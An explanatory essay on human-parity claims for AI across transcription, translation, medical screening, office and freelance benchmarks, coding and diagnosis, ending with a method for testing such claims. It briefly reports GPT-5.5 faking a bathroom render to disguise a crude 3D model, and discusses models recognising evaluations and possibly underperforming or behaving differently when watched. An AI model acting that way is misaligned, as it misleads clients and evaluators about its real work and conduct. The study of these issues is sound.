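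| Who or what transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's least accurate transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's most accurate transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, whether a system reaches human parity depends on which transcribers it is compared with. Microsoft's system beat the company's own transcribers by about 21 words in 21,400. It would have beaten one of IBM's three transcribers before their transcripts were checked, but none of them afterwards. Both human baselines are defensible. Microsoft measured professionals on an ordinary working day, while IBM measured selected professionals taking great care and used the best of the three. A company replacing a routine transcription service needs the Microsoft figure, but a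 court that wants an exact record needs something closer to IBM's.

On CallHome the choice matters much less, because all of IBM's transcribers were clearly better than either system. Humans had a lower error rate there mostly because they left out fewer words.

Saon and colleagues also explained why machines did so much better on Switchboard. Of its 40 test speakers, 36 also appear in the standard training recordings, some in up to eight conversations, so a system could learn their voices in advance. Very little of IBM's training material resembled CallHome, which supplied only 15 of about 1,975 hours. The Switchboard score therefore partly reflected familiarity with the speakers' voices and style of talk.

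In 2020, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans (*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*). The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the five, still had error rates of 27% and 15%.

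Those figures are not comparable with the 5.8% from 2016, because the recordings and products were different and the study did not measure professional transcribers' error rate on the same interviews. But they show that a low error rate on one well-studied set of callers is weak evidence of the rate for other speakers. The gap persisted when Black and white speakers used identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it mainly to how the systems processed the sound of the speech, and suggested training on more varied recordings to reduce it.

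As of 2026, speech recognition is routine in phones and meeting software, but whether it matches a human transcriber still depends on the speaker, the recording and how carefully the transcriber works.

### Chinese news in English

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity in Chinese-to-English translation based on scores from bilingual crowd workers. The workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The scores showed no significant difference between Microsoft's best system and professional translators, which the team treated as parity. The system scored clearly higher than non-professional translators.

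They also published their data, so others could repeat the comparison within months. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) compared the same human and machine translations but changed the method in three ways. The judges were professional translators, they chose the better of two translations instead of scoring each one, and they saw whole articles as well as single sentences. One group saw the Chinese original and assessed the meaning, while another saw only the English and assessed how well it read. The table leaves out ties.

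| What the judges assessed | Preferred the human translation, single sentences | Preferred the human translation, whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 46% (86 of 189) | 58% (104 of 178) |
| Quality of the English | 62% (106 of 172) | 69% (99 of 143) |

Only the 46% result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It is also the result for Microsoft's original question, which was about the meaning of individual sentences. The original finding therefore held up with professional judges and a different scoring method, but not when the judges read whole articles or considered the quality of the English.

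To see why context mattered, Läubli and colleagues looked at articles where judges were split when they compared single sentences but strongly preferred the human translation when they compared whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation had "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A judge who sees one sentence may accept any of these names, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps. The system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent.

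The judges clearly preferred human translation on average, but agreement among them was only slight to fair, which weakens the evidence.

The choice of text also mattered. About half the articles in the test set had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test, so the system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the other language than text written from scratch, so it is easier to translate. Läubli and colleagues used only the 123 articles originally written in Chinese. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Toral and colleagues, tested this factor directly and found that the evidence for parity did not hold for texts originally written in Chinese. Professional translators in that study also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine translations.

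Several of these critics later worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which concluded that weaknesses in the design of the evaluation had produced the finding of parity. Microsoft had followed the field's accepted best practice, which was good enough while machine translation was obviously worse than human translation, but failed when the remaining differences became too subtle for crowd workers to notice when judging one sentence at a time.

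General-purpose language models in 2026 translate whole documents at once, which the 2018 system could not do. A claim of parity still has to be tested separately for each language pair and kind of text.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Screening means photographing the back of the eye and having a trained person grade the picture. In 2016, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google described a neural network that grades these pictures in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*. At a setting chosen to miss few cases, it detected 97.5% of the cases that needed referral in one test set and 96.1% in another, and wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the rest.

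This human baseline was unusually strong. At least seven ophthalmologists graded each picture, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. The network performed about as well as the individual ophthalmologists, even though they had a slight advantage because their own grades counted toward the verdict.

A comparison in Thailand favoured the network even more. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested it on more than 25,000 stored images from the national screening programme. The network detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's regional graders, and raised slightly more false alarms. This time the images came from the population being screened, and the network was compared with the people who normally graded them.

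But the comparison used only pictures clear enough to grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google observed the system in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures as too poor to assess. Nurses took the pictures in busy clinics, and only two clinics had a room they could make completely dark.

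A rejected picture does not count as a missed case or a false alarm, so rejections do not lower the accuracy figures. Under the clinics' rules, a patient whose picture the system rejected had to see a specialist on another day, often a long journey away, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. If each patient had one picture taken of each eye, between 21% and 42% of patients would have had at least one rejection, depending on how often the system rejected both of a patient's pictures.

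The system also needed an internet connection, because it analysed the pictures on remote computers. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study, because the nurses expected it to lead to unnecessary trips to hospital. None of these problems would have shown up in a test on stored pictures, however large or representative.

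*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses 283 reported AI failures to classify how products go wrong, and lists unanticipated interactions after deployment separately from engineering failures. The Thai clinics are a good example of such interactions. The network graded clear pictures as accurately as promised, and the problems came from the lighting, the connection and the referral rule.

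Those are easier to fix than a network that cannot read the images. In a later trial, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, the system screened more than 7,600 patients in Thai primary care. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who graded the same patients' images, and the false alarm rates were nearly equal. As of 2026, clinics in several countries use automated screening for diabetic eye disease in routine care.

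## Parity claims for frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Google's eye-screening network did one job, so its developers could compare it with the people who already did that job. A frontier model can draft a contract, repair a program or suggest a diagnosis, so no single group of people is the natural comparison, and developers claim parity one benchmark at a time. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it works them out. GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

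This claim is narrower than many from 2015. Kamradt gives the task and the metric, and claims parity only on the benchmark. But the announcement does not describe the people whose results form the baseline, and readers need other tests to tell whether the model can do a particular job.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI built one such test itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work, and supplied a finished version of each. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

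Other experts in the same occupation then compare unlabeled versions from a model and the professional, spending over an hour on each comparison. They can sometimes guess which is the model's, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Because ties count in the model's favour, parity is not exactly 50%. If t is the share of ties, two equally good workers would each win (1 − t)/2 of the comparisons, and each would score

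(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

In the first results, from 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1 with 47.6%, which is below parity whatever the share of ties. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. Wins and ties together give it a score of 74%, while parity with that many ties is 57%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, released in April. OpenAI does not give the share of ties, but 84.9% would mean parity only if 70% of the comparisons were ties.

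On this test, the model scores above the human baseline. The experts who graded the 2025 results agreed with one another only 71% of the time, but random disagreement would pull the score towards 50%, so it cannot explain a score of 85%. A shared preference for neat formatting could explain it. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has not explained how it got the graders to think like a paying customer instead of judging by appearance. The baseline for each task is also one piece of work by one professional, and it is unclear whether the pay gave these professionals enough reason to make their tasks realistic.

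#### The same model on two tests

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients on the hiring platform Upwork. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI model's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

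GPT-5.5, the model that scored 84.9% on GDPval, scored 6.3% here.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240, mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
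| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Latest best score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 21.25% (October 2026) |

In both tests, human judges compare the model's work with a professional's, and ties count as successes. Most of the 79-point difference must therefore come from the tasks. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the answer is usually a document. Most projects in the index produce visual or audio work, which requires a model to operate design software and notice when the result looks wrong. In the first round of tests, 46% of the failed projects contained poor-quality work, some of it "child-like", and 36% were incomplete, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page by Scale Labs, one of the two organisations that run the index.

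The length of the projects does not seem to explain the failures. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, found that models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, and failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

Neither test represents office work or freelancing as a whole. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or whose results take time to appear. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on conversation, a company's own software or unwritten knowledge. Its instructions also contain everything the worker needs, whereas most jobs involve finding out what somebody wants. Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did worse with less context. HiL-Bench, a separate benchmark that tests whether agents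 notice missing information and ask about it, is further from saturation. Scale Labs lists scores of 80% for the leading model, Meta's Muse Wonder, and 65% for GPT-6 Astra.

Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score highly on such tests to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it. This view fits the evidence on GDPval better than the claim that AI can do 85% of office work or the claim that the benchmark is meaningless.

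#### How far the scores moved in 2026

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led the index in October. They completed 51 (21.25%) and 50 (20.83%) of the 240 projects, so there is no real difference between them. A year earlier, the best system had completed six.

Some of the gain came from changes in how the testers ran the models. In the first evaluations, a model had one hour and up to $30 for each project, on a computer with little relevant software. By July 2026 it had 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second copy of the model criticized the work and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, except for Claude Fable 5, which came first with 15.8% and had $150 because it is more expensive to run. These are operating conditions, like the threshold and the camera in face recognition, and it is impossible to tell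 from the published scores how much of the gain came from them and how much from better models.

GDPval scores also depend on such choices. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a general instruction to check its work carefully. The instruction removed stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of the model's PDF files. A low score can thus understate what a model can do, which rarely happens with a face recognition algorithm.

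Missing results can also affect a score. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of 240 projects, of which it had completed 16.1%. Counting the remaining 22 as failures would lower the score to 14.6%. Counting missing cases as failures is better than leaving them out, as the accuracy figures for eye screening did with rejected pictures.

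A score of 100% on the index would be far above human level, because a second, equally skilled freelancer would sometimes produce worse work than the reference. By the same arithmetic as on GDPval, parity lies somewhere between 50% and 100%. The best models score well below that range, but their distance from parity is smaller than the difference between 21 and 100.

#### Machines as judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers would like to automate it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The team adjusted the judge until its results for four older systems matched the 3.3% success rate found by human graders, but it greatly overestimated the success rates of two newer models.

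| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this could happen. The client wanted photorealistic pictures made from a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture. A judge would have to inspect the 3D file to notice, and today's AI models are weak at operating 3D software.

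The AI judge did rank the systems in nearly the right order, much as the original ImageNet test did with networks.

Most of the newest GDPval results only rank models against each other. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra contains no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, nine points ahead of Muse Wonder Full, with a margin of error of about 26 points. The ratings come from comparisons between models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The comparisons include no human work, so the ratings cannot show how any of these models compares with a professional.

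### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming is easier to grade because a computer can run a project's tests on the new code to check whether it works. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared project, also care whether others can read the code and build on it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference twice. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge into the project. Common faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code.

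The second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked four maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI systems released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. METR also had them review changes written by people that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. METR adjusted the estimate of about half for this strictness, so that it would not count faults that reviewers find in everyone's code against the AI systems. METR adds that the AI systems had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review, so the result is not a limit on what the models could do.

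Models have improved a great deal since. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long programming problems, according to Scale Labs. It scores 53.4% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, which judges whether a maintainer would merge the change. Because the tasks also differ, the 46-point gap does not measure the effect of the merge standard alone. The second score is still more useful to a developer choosing a model to work without supervision.

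#### Old and new security flaws

OpenAI made a comparison in computer security much like the repeated ImageNet test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Older flaws are widely discussed online and may appear in a model's training data, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months.

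| Model | ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. The 39% is still not reassuring, because a model that falls far short of its benchmark score can do things that few people can. While working on the new set, GPT-6 Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

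#### Developers with and without AI

A benchmark that scores finished code doesn't measure whether the tool helps the person using it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and listed 246 tasks. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

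The result came from 16 developers using early-2025 models on familiar projects, so it could not prove that AI coding tools do not work, though many people cited it as proof. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the trial had problems. Among developers from the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

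METR considers both figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR thinks the tools probably save experienced developers time now, but it cannot tell from its data how much.

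But both trials show that the time people save by using a model can't be inferred from the model's score, and in 2025 even the people doing the work misjudged it.

### Diagnosis with and without the usual help

In June 2025, Microsoft announced a diagnostic system that was about four times as accurate as experienced doctors. The study behind it, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. For each case, the system or the doctor received a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. This is closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam, in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. At its most accurate setting, the system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while the 21 doctors averaged 20%.

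The doctors were general practitioners and hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, and the rules barred them from using search engines, reference works or AI. That rule makes sense for measuring unaided skill, as Nori and colleagues wanted to do, but a generalist who meets a baffling case at work will look things up, ask a colleague or send the patient to a specialist. The human baseline is the score of doctors without any of those options, on cases that a journal chose because they were unusual.

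Every patient in the set also had a serious or rare illness. Most people who see a general practitioner do not, and a system that looks for rare diseases in all of them could order many needless tests. The study could not measure this because its set contained the wrong mixture of cases. LFW could not predict the share of false alerts on a street for the same reason.

The result is still impressive, because the same rules applied to the machine and the doctors, and the 65-point gap is very large. Access to a textbook would probably have narrowed the gap, but no one has measured by how much.

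#### Patients who ask a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial led from the University of Oxford. In it, 1,298 members of the public in Britain each read one of ten medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

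When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the group without the models.

In the conversations, people left out important symptoms, and the models mentioned several possible conditions without making clear which mattered. People then often failed to pick the right one. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, a cheap and common way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail.

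The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which date from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also only imagining that they were ill. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, but it is strong evidence that a model's score when it takes an exam alone does not measure how well patients will do when they use it.

Results from working clinics are more encouraging when the user is a clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. For some clinicians, an OpenAI model checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those clinicians. The study makes no claim of parity, because the clinicians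 remained in charge and it compared clinicians with and without the tool. That comparison is more useful to a clinic deciding whether to buy the tool than comparing the model with a doctor would be.

### General models and faces

General-purpose models can also answer questions about faces, although they weren't designed to. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions across 14 tasks, including face recognition and face authentication. It found "significant room for improvement" even in advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

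Both models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what general models can do at the end of 2026. The format would also limit what newer models' scores could show, because multiple-choice questions have no threshold and the test averages only about 360 questions per task. By the rule of three, a model that made no mistakes on 360 questions could still have an error rate of 0.8%, or one in 120. Specialised algorithms work at false match rates thousands of times lower. A high score on such a test would be as poor a guide to performance in identity checks as LFW accuracy was in 2015.

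### Claims that stand up better

Some recent claims avoid these problems by using questions whose answers did not exist when the model was tested, answers that a computer can check, or the best available human baseline.

#### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests on questions about events that have not happened yet, so developers cannot train or tune their models on the answers. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), from May to August 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

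A tie on a small test is weak evidence of equality, as with Microsoft's 2018 translation claim. This tie has more support, because the gap fell from 20 points to almost nothing and because AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. The humans in the tied test were professionals, and both sides benefited from teamwork, so averaging did not favour one side as it did on LFW. The finding covers only questions that Metaculus can settle within months. It is not yet known whether models forecast the next decade as well as people do.

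#### Physics calculations

A test can also prevent models from finding its answers by using unpublished work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of less than $3. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 89% to nearly 100%.

Several of the model's answers counted as wrong until a check showed that the error was in the human solution. LFW and ImageNet had the same difficulty once machines became accurate enough for wrong labels to matter. Unlike the other tests, this one bases its human comparison on an estimate that a typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day. That indicates how hard the problems are, but it is not a score for experts on the same 50 problems. The problems are also well defined, so the test does not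 measure skill at deciding which calculation is worth doing.

#### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests something close to that skill. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. It designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results, so the score did not depend on how well the model could program. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, compared the model with the best human attempt on each problem, and found that the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

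This parity claim is harder to dismiss than most because it compares the machine with the best attempt rather than an average. However, it covers only eight problems, all from AI research, where experiments are computer programs that produce results quickly. Comparing a machine with a biologist whose experiments take months would require a separate test.

#### Proofs

Checking a mathematical proof requires no human baseline. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. OpenAI reports that a version of GPT-5.5 found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some pattern is certain to appear in it, and that the proof was later verified in Lean. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about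 prime numbers, and the Lean community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Such a result does not depend on whether the model had seen similar problems, who judged it or how the test was run. People need only check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The result also holds in every setting, because it is a theorem.

A model's success on one famous problem is a poor guide to its chance of solving another unless its failures are also known. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. The claim that machines can now solve problems that defeated mathematicians for generations is sound, but measuring their average performance requires a test with a fixed list of problems, like the one in physics.

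### Where the analogy with face recognition fails

Face recognition's record is a good guide to how parity claims can go wrong, but general models differ from face recognition algorithms in ways that affect what a result measures and how long it stays valid.

General models change faster than deployed face recognition systems. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score from any OpenAI model rose from 6.3% in July 2026 to 20.83% in October, and the best overall score rose from 15.8% to 21.25%. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down and the Oxford finding about patients both concern models that most users have since replaced. Evidence that a claim failed can therefore go out of date as quickly as the claim. By contrast, the UK police database was still running a five-year-old face recognition algorithm in 2025, so a test of that version remained relevant throughout.

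The product may also differ from the system tested. OpenAI reports the highest score a model achieved at any effort level, and notes that its research set-up may give slightly different output from ChatGPT. A user on a lower-effort setting is using a different configuration from the one in the table. By contrast, a face recognition vendor can deliver exactly the algorithm that NIST tested, and the main remaining choice is the threshold.

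Open-ended tasks have no equivalent of face recognition's two error rates. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, but experts comparing two reports in GDPval disreed 29% of the time. A single score also doesn't show how serious the failures are. A report with an ugly layout and one with an invented figure both count as losses, though the second could cost a company far more. Nobody can list all the ways a report might fail, so there is no simple counterpart to the base-rate calculation that showed how many street alerts would be wrong.

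A low score also means something different for a general model than for a face recognition algorithm. Face recognition algorithms failed on dark or blurred pictures because the information was missing or the network could not use it. A general model that fails may succeed when given a clearer instruction, more time or a second attempt. The user can often provide these, whereas a traveller at a passport gate cannot improve the algorithm.

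Finally, a general model may detect that it is being tested, whereas a face recognition algorithm processes a NIST photograph like any other. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether its conduct was being tested.

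Recognising a test matters less when the test measures ability, such as a physics calculation, because the model still has to find the answer. It could in principle do worse on purpose, but the parity claim would then understate its ability. Recognition is a greater problem for claims about conduct, such as the claim that a model respects limits on its access as reliably as a careful employee. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in deployment, and a larger or more realistic set of test cases will not reveal the difference if the model can still recognise them.

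## How to test and report a parity claim

Claims about a model's ability are easier to check than claims about its conduct, which remain hard to verify. Many of the ability claims that failed in face recognition, speech and translation did so because the testers skipped a step they could have taken.

To illustrate the steps, suppose nurses at a hospital sort family doctors' referral letters to heart specialists into urgent and routine. A company offers a language model for the job and advertises that the model "matches human experts".

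### The use and the people

The hospital should first write down what the system will decide, what material it will use, and what will happen after each answer. Until it has done this, nobody can judge whether a test is relevant. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveyed 133 collections of face images made between 1976 and 2019. It found that evaluations did not make clear where a system would operate, its technical limits or its appropriate uses. It contrasted near-perfect benchmark scores with trials such as one by New York's transport authority, in which the system identified nobody correctly.

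The next choice is the human baseline, which should come from the people who do the work now, in this case the hospital's own nurses. Heart specialists might sort the letters better, but they are not the people the model would replace or assist. Several nurses should take part, because results from only two are weak evidence about nurses in general, even if each sorts 1,000 letters.

The people who set the human score also need a reason to try. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems of the time beat the human score on six of them. On one of the six, the workers earned $3.60 an hour. On another, people got 18.2% of the yes-or-no answers wrong, and nobody reported what they were paid. People often answered only a small sample of the questions, in one case 3%, while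 the systems answered them all. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the claims of superhuman performance had no adequate basis, and that the same evidence could not show people to be better either. They recommend training people properly, paying them more and publishing each person's answers, so that others can work out how far the best and worst differ.

### Equal conditions

The nurses can open a patient's record, but the model may receive only the letter. The hospital should either give the model the record too or report the difference in access, because that difference, rather than skill, could explain a gap in the scores.

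Small differences in test conditions can greatly change human scores. When Kang and colleagues gave people the original two to five answer options instead of just two, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang's participants never averaged more than 60.6%. Some of the details may have been too small to see on a screen of fixed size. The team recommends showing people the question first, letting them look for as long as they like, and giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring. Where details matter, people should be able to zoom in.

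The time nurses get should depend on the claim being tested. If they normally spend two minutes on a letter, a comparison with the present service should give them two minutes. A test of the best that nurses can do should give them as long as they want. The model's computing time and number of attempts should also fit the claim, since its score may depend on both.

### Cases from the place of use

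The test should use recent letters that arrived at this hospital, taken in order or at random, to keep the natural mix of easy and hard letters, including unreadable scans. A letter that the model cannot process should count as an error, or at least appear in the results, since the eye-screening system in Thailand looked more useful than it was when its accuracy figures left out rejected pictures.

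*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues), first released by a Stanford-led group in 2020, is the best-known protocol for testing face recognition in new settings. Its central idea is that buyers should test a system on labelled images from their own cameras, and it recommends making the purchase depend on the result. Sellers should provide the access this requires. Resaro, which tested a face recognition system for a buyer, gives two further reasons for such tests. The buyer's system had to run on small devices at the site, whereas standard benchmarks assume powerful servers, and some vendors do not sell the algorithm they submitted to NIST.

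A theoretical result from November 2026 describes when a public benchmark can replace such a test (Talwar, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*). Suppose a model may have seen the test cases during training, and an evaluator sees only its answers to those cases. The evaluator can estimate the model's accuracy in use only if a fairly small number of distinct cases makes up most of that use. A transport company's chatbot may meet this condition if most passengers ask the same few hundred questions, such as the price of a monthly pass. It then does not matter whether the model has memorised the answers. Referral letters do not meet the condition, because every letter is new. Memorised answers can greatly raise a score. Declerck and colleagues cite a question-answering system whose accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions that had no counterpart in its training data.

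### The threshold and the cost of errors

The model gives each letter an urgency score. Before the test, the hospital should choose the score above which a letter counts as urgent and write down how bad each kind of error is. It might decide, for example, that missing one urgent letter is as bad as giving ten routine patients an urgent appointment.

The right threshold for a test is the one that the product's users will apply. A tester who chooses the threshold after the test can pick the one that looks best. Raji and Fried describe how Amazon retested its face recognition product at a higher threshold after researchers reported poor results for some groups, although its police customers were using the much lower default. Ho and colleagues add that Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% for police work, while one sheriff's office said it neither set nor used a threshold. A test at 99% would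 have revealed little about the product's performance there.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

Suppose the nurses sort 90% of letters correctly and the model 85%, so the model makes 50% more errors. If each sorts 100 letters, a standard significance test will find no significant difference about 81% of the time. With 1,000 letters each, that figure falls to 8%. A company that treats "no significant difference" as parity is therefore much more likely to be able to claim parity if it runs a small test. As *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out, reducing the number of participants does not make two groups more equal. Microsoft's 2018 definition of parity in translation had this weakness.

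Medical researchers handle the problem with non-inferiority testing. Before the trial, they choose a margin, which is the largest shortfall that would not matter in practice. Afterwards, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the new treatment and the old one. They call the new treatment non-inferior only if the whole interval rules out a shortfall as large as the margin. To call the two treatments equivalent, the interval must also rule out an advantage that large.

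The table applies this to the hospital with a margin of 2 percentage points. The interval is for the model's accuracy minus the nurses' accuracy, and the model and the nurses sort different letters.

| Letters per side | Nurses | Model | 95% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 85% | −14.1 to +4.1 | No | Not shown |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | −8.3 to +8.3 | No | Not shown |
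| 3,530 | 90% | 90% | −1.4 to +1.4 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes, the model is worse | Yes |

In the second row, the scores are identical, but the test is too small to rule out a shortfall of 8 points. In the last row, the model is almost certainly a little worse than the nurses, but the hospital can still accept the model if it stands by its stated margin.

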